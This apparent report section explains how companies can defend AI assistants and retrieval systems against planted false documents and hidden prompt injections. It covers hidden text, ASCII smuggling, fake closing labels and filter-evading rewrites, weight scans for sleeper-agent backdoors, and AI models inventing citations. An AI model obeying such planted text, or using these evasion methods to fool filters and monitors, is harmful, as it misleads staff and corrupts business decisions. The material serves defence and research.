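Scans check the model itself for signs of tampering. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified the planted answer from the edited weights alone with up to 99% accuracy and reversed up to 94% of edits. These are best-case results, and *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) still describes returning a model to its original state as challenging. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could also identify the unusual weight changes in its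 sleeper agents.

Fine-tuning can be harder to detect than a direct edit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on false facts leaves traces in a model's internal activity. Using fewer false documents or mixing in unrelated text made the traces fainter but also weakened the effect of the false training, so an attacker has to give up some of that effect to hide the tampering better.

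Plausibility also helps an attacker avoid detection. Slocum and colleagues trained detectors to separate planted falsehoods from true statements inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors caught most of the falsehoods but missed every one about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model contains no believable lies about recent business news. A company that uses a model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it can't run these scans and must depend on the developer's checks.

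## Defences that filter, separate or outvote false content

A company that can't scan a model for tampering can still control much of the text the model receives. Its first opportunity comes before a document becomes searchable.

### Limits on who may add documents

Eve's false sales report worked because she could save it where Copilot would find it. If the company had let Copilot take sales figures only from a folder that the finance department writes to, Eve could still have shared her report and colleagues could still have opened it, but Copilot would not have retrieved it to answer Bob's question. The company has to set up this restriction separately, because Copilot normally checks whether Bob may read a file, not whether the file's author may supply answers.

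A stricter version uses a manifest, a list of approved files with a hash of each one. The indexing software skips any file that is missing from the list or no longer matches its hash. This keeps out strangers' uploads and unapproved edits to genuine files, but it doesn't stop a false document that an approver accepts. In Måløy's Word attack, the altered report comes from a colleague who believes it, so it would probably be approved. The company could lower that risk by keeping AI-written drafts out of the index until someone has compared them with their sources.

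Approval also takes time. The assistant can't use a new price list until somebody approves it, so staff in a hurry may paste the file into the chat instead, which avoids the check.

The survey by Xu and colleagues includes four defence studies that work mainly at this stage. Two trace a bad answer back to the documents that caused it, after the harm is done. A third attaches cryptographic proof of origin to the evidence behind an answer. Only the fourth, D-RAG, deals with access to the document store.

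### Extracting only what a reader would see

The software then converts each approved file into text, and hidden passages get in at this step. To keep them out, an extractor can apply the file's display rules and drop any text a reader wouldn't see, or it can make an image of the page and read the words with optical character recognition (OCR).

Some hidden text doesn't depend on styling. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that copy the ordinary letters but that most programs don't display. An attacker can write an instruction in them, a trick known as ASCII smuggling, and a model may still decode it. Microsoft (2026) recommends stripping these characters before a filter or an assistant reads the message. The company's first detector flagged every email that contained them, so it kept catching harmless messages with the emoji flags of England,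 Scotland or Wales, which also use tag characters.

The corrected detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The sample Microsoft examined contained no instructions to an AI. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them. The same trick could break up the words of a planted instruction, so the text has to be cleaned before it is filtered. Microsoft's email filter can also take a picture of a message and check the words in it.

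A PDF's drawing instructions set the position, size and colour of each piece of text, and one display mode makes text invisible. A filter can use these instructions to detect sentences that lie beyond the edge of the page or are white on white. After the text is extracted, hidden sentences look like any others, and a filter can judge only their wording.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested how much these clues help. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, including invoices, memos and policy notices, and made altered versions with hidden instructions. They also made harmless matched versions, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that a program had edited the file. They kept 2,919 of the 29,322 PDFs for the final test, and 973 of those contained an instruction.

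PromptGuard, Meta's program for flagging likely attacks in text, received only the extracted text and caught 25% of the attacks. A detector that combined the text with layout features caught 971 of the 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files. Layout alone was not enough, as the best layout-only model had an F1 score of 0.651, compared with 0.960 for the combined detector. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

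The gap between PromptGuard and the combined detector overstates the value of layout, because the combined detector had trained on files from this collection and PromptGuard had not. A text-only model also trained on them scored perfectly, partly by recognising marker phrases the generator had added to the attacks. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed those phrases for the combined detector but reported no text-only model trained under the same conditions, so it's unclear how much of the 0.960 came from layout.

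The false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the overall rate of 4%. The detector was right on 95.9% of the attacks and their matched versions, so nearly all 78 false alarms must have fallen on the matched versions, about 8% of which were wrongly flagged. Li found plenty of legitimate hidden content, so real office files resemble the matched versions more than the clean files. Even at 4%, a company that received 10,000 PDFs, ten of them attacks, would get about 400 false alarms.

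The detector also did badly on instructions spelled out in acrostics when it had not been trained on that type of attack. It ranked the attack above its harmless match in only 42% of those pairs, which is worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian didn't test scanned pages, files from real companies or attackers who knew how the detector worked.

All their hidden passages were instructions. A detector that relies partly on wording might miss a hidden claim such as Li's false certification, but an extractor that drops invisible text would remove it whatever it said, which is a good reason to clean files as well as scan them. Neither step removes false statements in visible text.

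### Microsoft's filter for email

In July 2026, Microsoft added a protection to Defender that checks emails for planted instructions before they reach the inbox. According to O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), it decodes disguised text, then examines the subject, body, HTML styling, hidden text and any quoted or forwarded messages. A language model classifies the content, and Defender combines the result with its other email checks. If Defender finds a planted instruction, it treats the message as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it.

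Microsoft's revised notice, *MC1422060* (2026), moves the general release from early September to early October. The protection is on by default, but only for customers with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out a possible gap in shared mailboxes, such as a department's invoice mailbox. Copilot can read these if the user has access, and outsiders can send email to them, so the company should license them for the protection too.

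The filter covers only email. Collab365 Spaces' *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* warns that the filter doesn't make files, Teams messages or web pages safe. O365Reports' list of what Defender examines doesn't include attachments, although the same article says hostile prompts can be hidden in them. For files in SharePoint, Nakibly describes a separate Defender feature that flags a malicious file in Copilot's activity records and identifies it for investigators.

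Microsoft's notice lists attacks that steal data, discover an assistant's tools or expose its system prompt, but not attacks that insert false facts. The filter might still catch O365Reports' example, a hidden order to report that an invoice has already been paid, because it looks like an instruction, but a sentence that merely states that the invoice has been paid looks like ordinary business email. The notice gives no detection rate for either kind of text.

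The rule that stops Copilot from using outside email doesn't have to recognise an attack, so it blocks a plain false statement as reliably as an instruction. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that the rule doesn't require Plan 2.

### Marking outside text and ranking instructions

Removing hidden formatting can't stop every indirect prompt injection, because even a plain text file can carry one (Microsoft, 2025). Two further defences try to change how the model treats the text it receives.

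The first is marking, in which the software puts labels around each outside passage and the system prompt tells the model to treat anything between them as information, never as an instruction. An attacker who knows the label can add a fake closing label followed by a command, so the software should choose a new random label for each request. The software can also insert a marker between all the words of the passage, so that no part of it looks like the operator's own text. The model may still ignore the labels and markers.

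The second is training, in which developers give the model examples of conflicting instructions from different sources and reward it for following the higher-ranking source. The operator's system prompt usually ranks first, followed by the user's request. Text in documents and search results ranks last, and the model should not treat anything in it as an instruction.

Training of this kind probably helps explain why the Claude model in Watson and colleagues' tests resisted overrides far better than it resisted false corrections. A model can use a ranking of sources to decide which instructions to obey and still not know which facts to believe. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know its contents, and those include any false price in it.

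Separate programs that check retrieved text also have difficulty detecting altered facts. Giri and colleagues' checking agent reliably blocked planted instructions but struggled to detect a swapped name or value.

Labels can also rate a source's credibility, which bears more directly on whether the model accepts its content. He cites a 2026 test by J. Liang and colleagues in which such labels lowered the success rate of an attack on a graph-based system from 89.2% to 45.7%. Nearly half of the attacks still worked because the model could accept a passage despite its poor rating.

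These results can also make a defence look more effective than it is if the attacker never adapts to it. In a study by X. Yang and colleagues, also cited by He, a program that re-ranked search results pushed planted passages down the list. When the attacker changed about 1% of the characters, the attack regained most of its original success rate. Xu and colleagues found that few defences for RAG systems have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. RobustRAG is one of the exceptions.

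### RobustRAG: one answer per passage

Xiang and colleagues proposed RobustRAG in 2024. It accepts that some false passages will reach the model and limits what each of them can do. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, and Xu and colleagues both describe its basic procedure:

1. The search retrieves its top passages as usual.
2. The software sends the question to the model once for each passage, without showing it any of the others.
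3. The model answers from that passage alone.
4. The software combines the separate answers and keeps what enough of them support.

Suppose the search returns ten passages about the fictional company's fourth-quarter sales. Nine give the true figure of $4.2 million. The tenth is a forged memo that gives $5.1 million and describes every other figure as out of date. In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all ten together, and the memo's claim may lead it to discard the other nine, as happened with CorruptRAG's passages. In RobustRAG, the model answers from each passage in a separate request, so the memo can't affect the other nine answers. The system counts nine answers of $4.2 million and one of $5.1 million, and reports $4.2 million.

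In the simplest version, a plain vote, the true answer wins when *g* > *f*, where *g* is the number of genuine passages that lead the model to the true answer and *f* is the number of planted passages, all assumed to support the same false answer. Passages that don't contain an answer are not counted.

| Passages with the true figure | Passages with no figure | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
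| 9 | 0 | 1 | True figure wins |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | True figure wins |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | Tie |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | False figure wins |

Multiple-choice answers are easy to count. Free answers need another step, because "$4.2 million" and "about 4.2m dollars" should count as the same vote.

Unlike most defences, RobustRAG can guarantee mathematically that its answers to some questions will stay correct whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows the method. According to Xu and colleagues, this guarantee holds only if the attacker controls a limited number of passages and there is enough genuine evidence to outweigh them. Under those conditions, RobustRAG certified correct answers for 69% to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice set and 31% to 38% in a set with free-form answers. These are minimum figures, so real attacks might do less damage.

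The guarantee applies to passages rather than independent sources, so if five colleagues save memos that repeat Eve's false figure, the memos count as five votes for a claim with one origin. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the genuine passages are accurate.

Reading passages separately has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. Ten passages require ten requests to the model, and some answers depend on several documents. If the 6% fall is in the quarterly report and the reason for it, a customer leaving over late deliveries, is in an email, no single request contains both facts. Voting is therefore better suited to looking up a price than to writing a summary.

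### RAGDefender: removing passages that look alike

Kim and colleagues designed RAGDefender to filter out planted passages before they reach the model. Passages planted for the same question tend to resemble one another, and the defence relies on this similarity. In one of their tests, the average cosine similarity was 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between genuine ones.

RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are false. For a question with a single-fact answer, it sorts the passages into two groups by similarity. It then picks the five most distinctive words in the whole set and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If more than half of the passages do, it uses the size of the larger group as its estimate. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller group. For questions that draw on several documents, it instead counts the passages that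 are unusually similar to the rest.

The second stage decides which passages to remove. If the estimate is *N*, RAGDefender takes the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 most similar pairs, or one pair if *N* is 1. It scores each passage based on how often it appears in those pairs and how similar the pairs are. It then removes the *N* passages with the highest scores, and the model answers from the rest.

On Natural Questions, with four planted passages for every genuine one, this defence cut the attack success rate with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG lowered it only to 69%, and Discern-and-Answer, which trains a model to spot conflicts between documents, lowered it to 24%.

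However, the comparison puts RobustRAG at a disadvantage. Each question came with one genuine passage that contained the answer and four related ones that didn't. Even at the mildest level of attack, the true answer had one vote against five, so these tests lay well outside RobustRAG's guarantee. They show how voting performs when its assumption fails, but provide little evidence about how it performs with nine genuine passages and one forgery.

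RAGDefender's results also depended on the RAG system it was added to. Kim and colleagues tested it in three other designs, with six planted passages for every genuine one. The attacks' average success rate fell from 64% to 13% in one design and from 74% to 19% in another, but only from 90% to 62% in the third.

Kim and colleagues also tested the filter against attackers who knew about it. When the attacker made the planted passages less alike, the success rate was 15%, compared with 97% without a defence. Replacing words with synonyms, rephrasing sentences or combining these methods gave rates of 8% to 13%. They designed these attacks themselves and left stronger ones to future work.

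The method took an average of 0.77 seconds per question, compared with 9.55 for RobustRAG, and it needs no extra model requests or graphics processor. With no attack under way, accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and by no measurable amount with the other models. The paper's prices are unclear because it lists RobustRAG with GPT-4o at $59, which is the cost of one run according to a table caption but of 100 runs according to the text.

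The paper is also unclear about how many passages the filter handled. It gives the number retrieved as five, but one test measures how well the filter found 20 planted passages. The number matters because Kim and colleagues warn that performance may be inconsistent when there are more than ten passages.

### Defences for a graph-based knowledge base

In He's test on building regulations, a false document could reach the model through the text or through LightRAG's network of extracted facts. He tested three defences on this system, separately and in every combination, against an attack that planted false relationships in the network.

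The first defence re-ranks the text chunks with the score

α × similarity + β × trust − γ × outlier

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. Trust is high if the chunk's file is on a manifest of official documents and its hash matches, and low if the software can't trace it. The outlier term penalises chunks that look unusual or that only one search route ranks highly. The second defence compares numbers in the network with a table of 145 official values and removes any relationship that contradicts it. The third checks whether each sentence of the finished answer follows from the evidence it cites. If not, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to read the original.

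He had decided in advance that the attack should succeed at most 10% of the time and at most half as often as without a defence. Six of the seven combinations met this target, and with all three defences the attack never succeeded. But four of the six included the check on finished answers, and when under attack those four refused 69% to 80% of questions. The check also lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when nothing had been planted. In the main tests it never identified a contradiction and only failed to confirm sentences, including true ones. An attack success rate of zero can therefore mean that the system has mostly stopped answering, and He argues that researchers should always report refusals beside it.

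The manifest did better, causing no measurable loss of accuracy on clean documents. However, it passed He's test for this only narrowly, and a version that searched the network differently lost 32 points. Attackers gained nothing by rewriting their documents to get past the defences. Rewriting can't help against a manifest because the manifest excludes any unlisted file, whatever it contains.

In a later experiment, He left a genuine amendment off the manifest, expecting the system to lose the information in it, but accuracy didn't fall measurably. LightRAG had already copied the amendment's wording into its descriptions of entities and relationships while building the network, and that wording still reached the model in 14 of the 16 cases that He could measure. The descriptions don't record which document they came from, so none of the three defences inspects them, and planted text can reach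 the model the same way. He therefore recommends that companies check and log every document before indexing, because filtering text chunks during the search is too late to keep a false document out of the network.

### When the contract is the only source

Most of these experiments used questions about public facts, but a manager might ask when the company has to pay a supplier. The correct answer, 60 days, might appear in one signed contract, while a forged amendment in the same folder gives 30 days.

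The vote is tied at one each. The tie is still useful if the software shows the manager both answers with their sources, but RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't apply. If somebody has edited the contract itself, the true answer gets no votes.

RAGDefender could remove genuine company files and keep a forgery, because genuine files often resemble one another. Suppose the search finds four nearly identical copies of the contract and the one forged amendment. The copies form the larger group and share the distinctive words, so by Kim and colleagues' formula the filter estimates that four passages are false. It then removes the four most similar passages, which are the genuine copies, and leaves the model with only the forgery. Removing duplicates first would avoid this but would bring back the tie between the contract and the forgery. A single forgery can also survive among varied documents. If the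 filter estimates that one passage is false, it removes one from the most similar pair, which may not include the forgery. Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender on public question sets, not on folders like this one.

The amendment also contains no instruction. It states a payment term in the same language as the other payment terms, so an injection filter has almost nothing to detect. Xu and colleagues see this as a general weakness of current defences, many of which assume that planted text looks abnormal. They recommend relying more on where a document came from and how it affects answers.

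| Defence | Plain false figure, several genuine sources | Plain false figure, one genuine source |
|---|---|---|
| Write limits and a manifest | Helps, unless an approved author added it | Helps in the same way, and also against edits to the source |
| Visible-text extraction | Helps only if the figure is hidden | Helps only if the figure is hidden |
| Injection filter | Little to find | Little to find |
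| Marking and ranked instructions | Little effect, though labels for credibility may help | Little effect, though labels for credibility may help |
| RobustRAG | Helps if genuine answers outnumber false ones | Can reveal a conflict but not settle it |
| RAGDefender | Helps if the attacker planted several similar passages | May remove the genuine source |
| Table of approved values | Helps if the table covers the figure | Helps if the table covers the figure |

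When there is only one genuine source, two of these defences still work against a visible false figure: control over who can add or change documents, and a table of approved values. A table like He's could hold the company's prices, payment terms and headline sales figures. Someone other than the documents' authors should maintain it, or one person could alter both. The table will never cover everything. He's table covered 74 of the 150 test questions, and one of the adaptive attacks moved the false value to something the table left out.

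Neither defence protects against a false number in a sales memo if no other copy of the memo exists, its author has permission to write it, and the table doesn't include its figures. The assistant will report the number just as it would a true one. To find the error, someone has to compare the memo with a record its author doesn't control, such as the accounts or customers' invoices.

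## How dependable the tools remain, and how to check and recover

A company can't check every answer against the accounts, so it has to decide which ones to check. An overall accuracy score is a poor guide, because an assistant can be right about almost everything and wrong about the one subject that somebody has tampered with.

### What an average leaves out

If a share *s* of the questions draws on false documents, the assistant's average accuracy is

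accuracy = (1 − *s*) × clean accuracy + *s* × corrupted accuracy

In the RAGStress tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 99.7% of questions correctly with clean documents and 74.7% with factually corrupted ones. If 5% of a company's questions draw on such documents, the average is

0.95 × 99.7% + 0.05 × 74.7% ≈ 98.5%

That is just over one percentage point below the clean score, yet a quarter of the answers on the affected subject are wrong. Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions a month, 50 of them about deliveries, and someone has falsified the delivery records. The staff would get about 13 wrong answers about deliveries and three about everything else. A test of 100 questions across all subjects would show one or two errors on average, and few companies would investigate that.

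With Qwen3-32B's scores from the same tests, the average would still be 96.5%, but 70% of the answers about deliveries would be wrong. Either model could do worse on a company's own records, because it can't check them from memory. A careful attacker might also affect far fewer than 5% of questions. If a forged contract affects one question in a thousand and the assistant gets it wrong every time, the average falls only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

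Accuracy by subject is more useful because a drop in one subject shows up in that subject's score. A company should also report worst-case accuracy, the lowest score under any kind of tampering it has tested. A test on a mix of good and bad documents can't replace the worst-case score. DeepSeek R1 scored nine percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with mixed documents, but that lead disappeared when every document contained factual corruption. Even the worst case tested may be milder than a determined attacker's tampering.

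The third figure to report is the share of false outputs that somebody catches before anyone uses them. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the 13 wrong answers about deliveries, about three get through. A company can't count errors that nobody noticed, so it has to insert known errors into a sample of outputs and see how many the reviewers find.

### How well people check

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested whether people could spot false claims in a study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They gave 162 members of the public claims that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and asked whether each one was correct. About 30% were plausible but false, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw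 a second AI's explanation of the answer.

| What people could consult | Average time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | About 26% | About 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | About 19% | About 16% |
| Second AI's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | About 60% | About 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages for accuracy and acceptance, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Neither overall accuracy nor people's confidence in their judgements differed significantly between the groups. The group with AI explanations readily accepted correct answers, which made up for most of the errors it missed, so the average again showed little sign of the problem.

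The second AI was poorly prompted because it was instructed to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. A neutral prompt might have done less harm. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people seemed not to have used the material provided, so the 26% describes people who opened the source and still missed the error. Professional reviewers might do better, particularly with documents they know well.

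In ordinary use, many people don't open the sources an AI system cites. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with the system whose references attracted the most attention, the students clicked on only about 12% of them. The sample is tiny, but the students had been told to look for errors, and a busy manager without that instruction may check even less.

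In a larger experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, let them search the web freely, and tracked the pages they opened. Some people checked everything and others never checked, depending mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from links in the chatbot's answers. People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, while ordinary web searches made no such difference.

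Employees may do the least checking on the questions that seem safest. In *VizCopilot* (2025), users of an office chatbot were less likely to check an answer when the request felt simple, and they were often wrong about that. "Summarise fourth-quarter sales" is the kind of request that feels simple.

### Citations, warnings and time pressure

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice an AI's errors. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

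General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't measurably change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. A company might therefore replace the general notice with an instruction for staff to compare every invoice amount with the purchase order. Blanchard and colleagues caution that few of these studies measured checking directly, and that evidence from real company assistants is rare.

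Tampering weakens both of the cues that helped, visible inconsistencies and cited sources. The summaries in Gibney's email test contained no visible inconsistency. The sources in the experiments described here were genuine, so people who opened them could find the truth, but a citation to a forged report takes the reader to the forgery.

Time pressure seems to make people follow AI advice somewhat more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed medical images with AI advice. A measure of how far they moved towards that advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry, a modest but statistically significant change.

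People also follow wrong advice when they have more time. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot, without saying that they had set it to give confident wrong answers to some of the puzzles. According to the abstract of *Thinking Fast, Slow and Artificial*, accuracy in the first experiment rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with working alone. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Most companies can't offer instant feedback, because nobody knows straight away whether a summary was right.

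Requiring people to confirm an answer doesn't ensure that they examine it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a research tool that stops at set points for the user's approval. After a short session, 22 of 63 users still reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked.

### Why a planted error looks normal

Staff who find a wrong figure will usually blame the model, and they will often be right. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found invented references in 56% of 25,530 AI outputs that cited sources. The researchers also examined 20 references that an automatic checker had passed as real and found that eight were invented.

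The 56% comes from an experiment on how training and prompts affect citations. Inventing a reference is a different failure from miscopying an invoice, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a company assistant gets an amount wrong. It does help explain why invented references no longer surprise people. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 31 of 75 AI users said they met invented citations often or very often. When asked what they did about suspicious references, 44% of respondents said they ignored them or checked privately.

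If an accountant corrects a false amount without reporting it, that invoice is safe, but nobody looks for the hidden text that caused the error. Keeping a shared error log takes little effort and could reveal a pattern. Planted errors are more likely than ordinary ones to concern the same supplier or favour the same side. A pattern isn't proof of tampering, since a badly formatted price list can also cause the same error repeatedly.

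### Checking an altered invoice amount

Suppose a haulage firm emails the fictional company an invoice for $8,400. Hidden text in the email makes the assistant report $46,200, much as it did in Gibney's test, and the summary goes to someone who approves payments.

The first check is to compare each number and date in the summary with its source record. A person who opens the invoice sees $8,400 and stops the payment. Software can make the same comparison if it reads the amount from a structured record, but not if it uses the extracted text that misled the assistant. This check can't find omissions, because if the summary leaves out a late-payment penalty, there is no number to compare. To find them, the reviewer has to start with the invoice and look for each important term in the summary.

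The second check requires a source that the invoice's author didn't write and can't change. The company's own purchase order qualifies, but an attachment to the same email doesn't, nor does a colleague's memo based on it. Accountants already compare invoices with purchase orders and delivery records (a "three-way match"), and a company should keep doing this even when an assistant reads the invoices.

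The fixed questions that test a system prompt can include a few sample invoices with known amounts. If someone has altered the prompt or the model, the results may change, but hidden text in one supplier's email doesn't affect them.

| Check | Hidden text in a genuine invoice email | A false amount on the invoice itself | A system prompt that alters every amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the invoice as displayed | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
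| Compare with the purchase order | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Sample invoices with known amounts | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Approval based on the summary alone | Finds it only if the amount looks odd | Finds it only if the amount looks odd | Finds it only if the amount looks odd |

The last check is human approval, and how much of it an output needs depends on what an error would cost. A review is worth its cost when

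*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the amount is false, *d* is the share of false amounts the reviewer detects, *L* is the loss from an undetected one, and *C* is the cost of the review. People with the full article in Irons and colleagues' experiment took 46 seconds and detected about 74% of the false answers. At $40 an hour, that time costs about 51 cents. Overpaying the haulage firm would lose $37,800 if the company never got it back, so the review pays for itself if more than about one amount in 55,000 is false. For a $10 expense claim, the threshold is about 7%.

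A company could use this to let small payments through, have one person check medium ones, and require two people for large ones. An attacker who learns the limits can keep each false amount below them, so someone should also check a random sample of the small payments. Approvers need to see the invoice and the purchase order. The experiment suggests they will miss many errors if they see only the summary and an AI's argument for it.

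### A second AI reader

A second model could do some of this checking at little cost, but not if it receives the same false input. If the company gives it the email's extracted text, it reads the same hidden notice and may confirm $46,200. Another developer's model may make the same mistake, as all three models did in Li's direct test. The second model should receive an image of the invoice as a person would see it, or the purchase order, and it shouldn't see the first model's explanation.

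The task an AI tool receives also seems to matter. Researchers have tested AI reviewers by inserting errors into scientific papers and asking the reviewers to find whatever was wrong. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the reviewers detected roughly half of the errors. The rate was about the same whether the other errors in the paper were subtle or blatant, so obvious errors didn't measurably distract them from subtle ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors, every system struggled with omissions. That study didn't measure false alarms.

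Narrower checks have done much better. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes separate AI auditors for citations and for claims. In three repetitions, the citation auditor flagged every citation that the researchers had pointed at the wrong paper, and the claim auditor flagged every claim that they had stretched beyond its evidence, with only two false alarms. The developers tested their own system on the kinds of errors it was built to find. Still, asking a second model whether an amount matches purchase order 1182 is probably better than asking it whether anything is wrong with a summary.

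### Recovering after a false answer

Suppose an accountant notices the $46,200 and the email turns out to contain hidden text. Deleting the email is tempting, but it would destroy the evidence and leave any copies of the false amount in place. A safer sequence is:

1. **Stop the affected function.** The company turns off invoice summaries and stops the assistant from writing to records. Other uses can continue if they don't share the altered component.
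2. **Preserve the logs.** Someone copies the email, the prompt, the search results, the stored memories and the index before anyone cleans them up.
3. **Find the altered component.** Investigators repeat the original request on an isolated copy of the system and change one part at a time.
4. **Rebuild the index or memory.** The company removes the false material and builds a new index from approved files, instead of editing the old one.
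5. **Trace the outputs.** Staff list every answer that used the altered component between the earliest possible date of the change and the shutdown.
6. **Correct the decisions.** The company recovers payments, amends records and contacts anyone outside who received the false information.

The third step can be fairly systematic:

| Change on the isolated copy | What to suspect if the answer becomes correct |
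|---|---|
| Remove one retrieved document or email | That item |
| Turn memory off | A stored note |
| Restore the approved system prompt | The prompt or its settings |
| Load a trusted copy of the model | The model |

Investigators should run each version of the system several times, since a model's answers vary. They should also keep the exact wording of the first request, in case it contains the trigger for a backdoor. If two parts have been tampered with, restoring only one may change nothing, so investigators may have to test combinations. A company that rents its model over the internet can't reload it, but can send the same text to another model and compare the answers.

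Rebuilding has to replace anything the software derived from the false document, such as the descriptions LightRAG generated in He's tests. A backup of the index isn't safe if the company made it after the tampering.

Tracing where the false material went is usually the largest job. If the assistant gives 200 answers a day and the material was available for 30 days, staff have 6,000 answers to check. If the logs record which documents went into each answer and 5% used the false one, they have 300. Staff then have to trace any saved answers into later documents. With self-copying text like Måløy's, a report that looks clean may have passed the text to another report before somebody edited it out. The function can restart once the rebuilt system passes its test questions and responds correctly when the original request is repeated.

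The company can't expect to pass the blame to its software. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

### Records that must already exist

None of this tracing is possible if the company starts keeping records only after the incident. It needs, at a minimum:

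- for each answer, the time, the user, the model version, the full prompt and the output
- the identity and hash of every document and memory entry in that prompt
- dated versions of files, memories, system prompts and search settings, with the name of whoever changed them
- a list of when each document entered and left the index
- links from saved answers to the records, payments and reports that used them
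- clean backups that the assistant and its ordinary users can't alter

The links to payments and reports are the hardest to keep, because people copy figures into slides and emails by hand. Labeling AI-written text helps, but the label is lost when someone pastes only the number.

These logs contain confidential material, so a company has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them. Thirty days would have been too short in the finance chief's case. It is more sensible to keep them for as long as the company might need to reverse the resulting decisions, though this is expensive for contracts that last several years.

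### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these precautions legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and how the provider measured them.

Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations.

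Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components, or that use inputs designed to make a model fail.

Most business assistants fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and safety functions in transport or surgery. A tool that scores job applicants, like the one in David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction, would normally count as high-risk, unlike one that summarises sales reports or supplier invoices.

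As of December 2026, Article 15 doesn't yet apply to any of them. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly.

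One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official benchmark for "appropriate" accuracy, and Article 15 doesn't expressly require them to report accuracy by subject or under attack. An average of 98.5% might look acceptable in the instructions even if the system were much less accurate on some subjects or when attacked.

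*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. The provisions name the poisoning of training data but not of a knowledge base, so a forged company document would be covered only if it counted as an input designed to cause a mistake or fell under the general duty to resist outsiders. That duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover an employee like Eve, who had permission to save her report in the shared folder.
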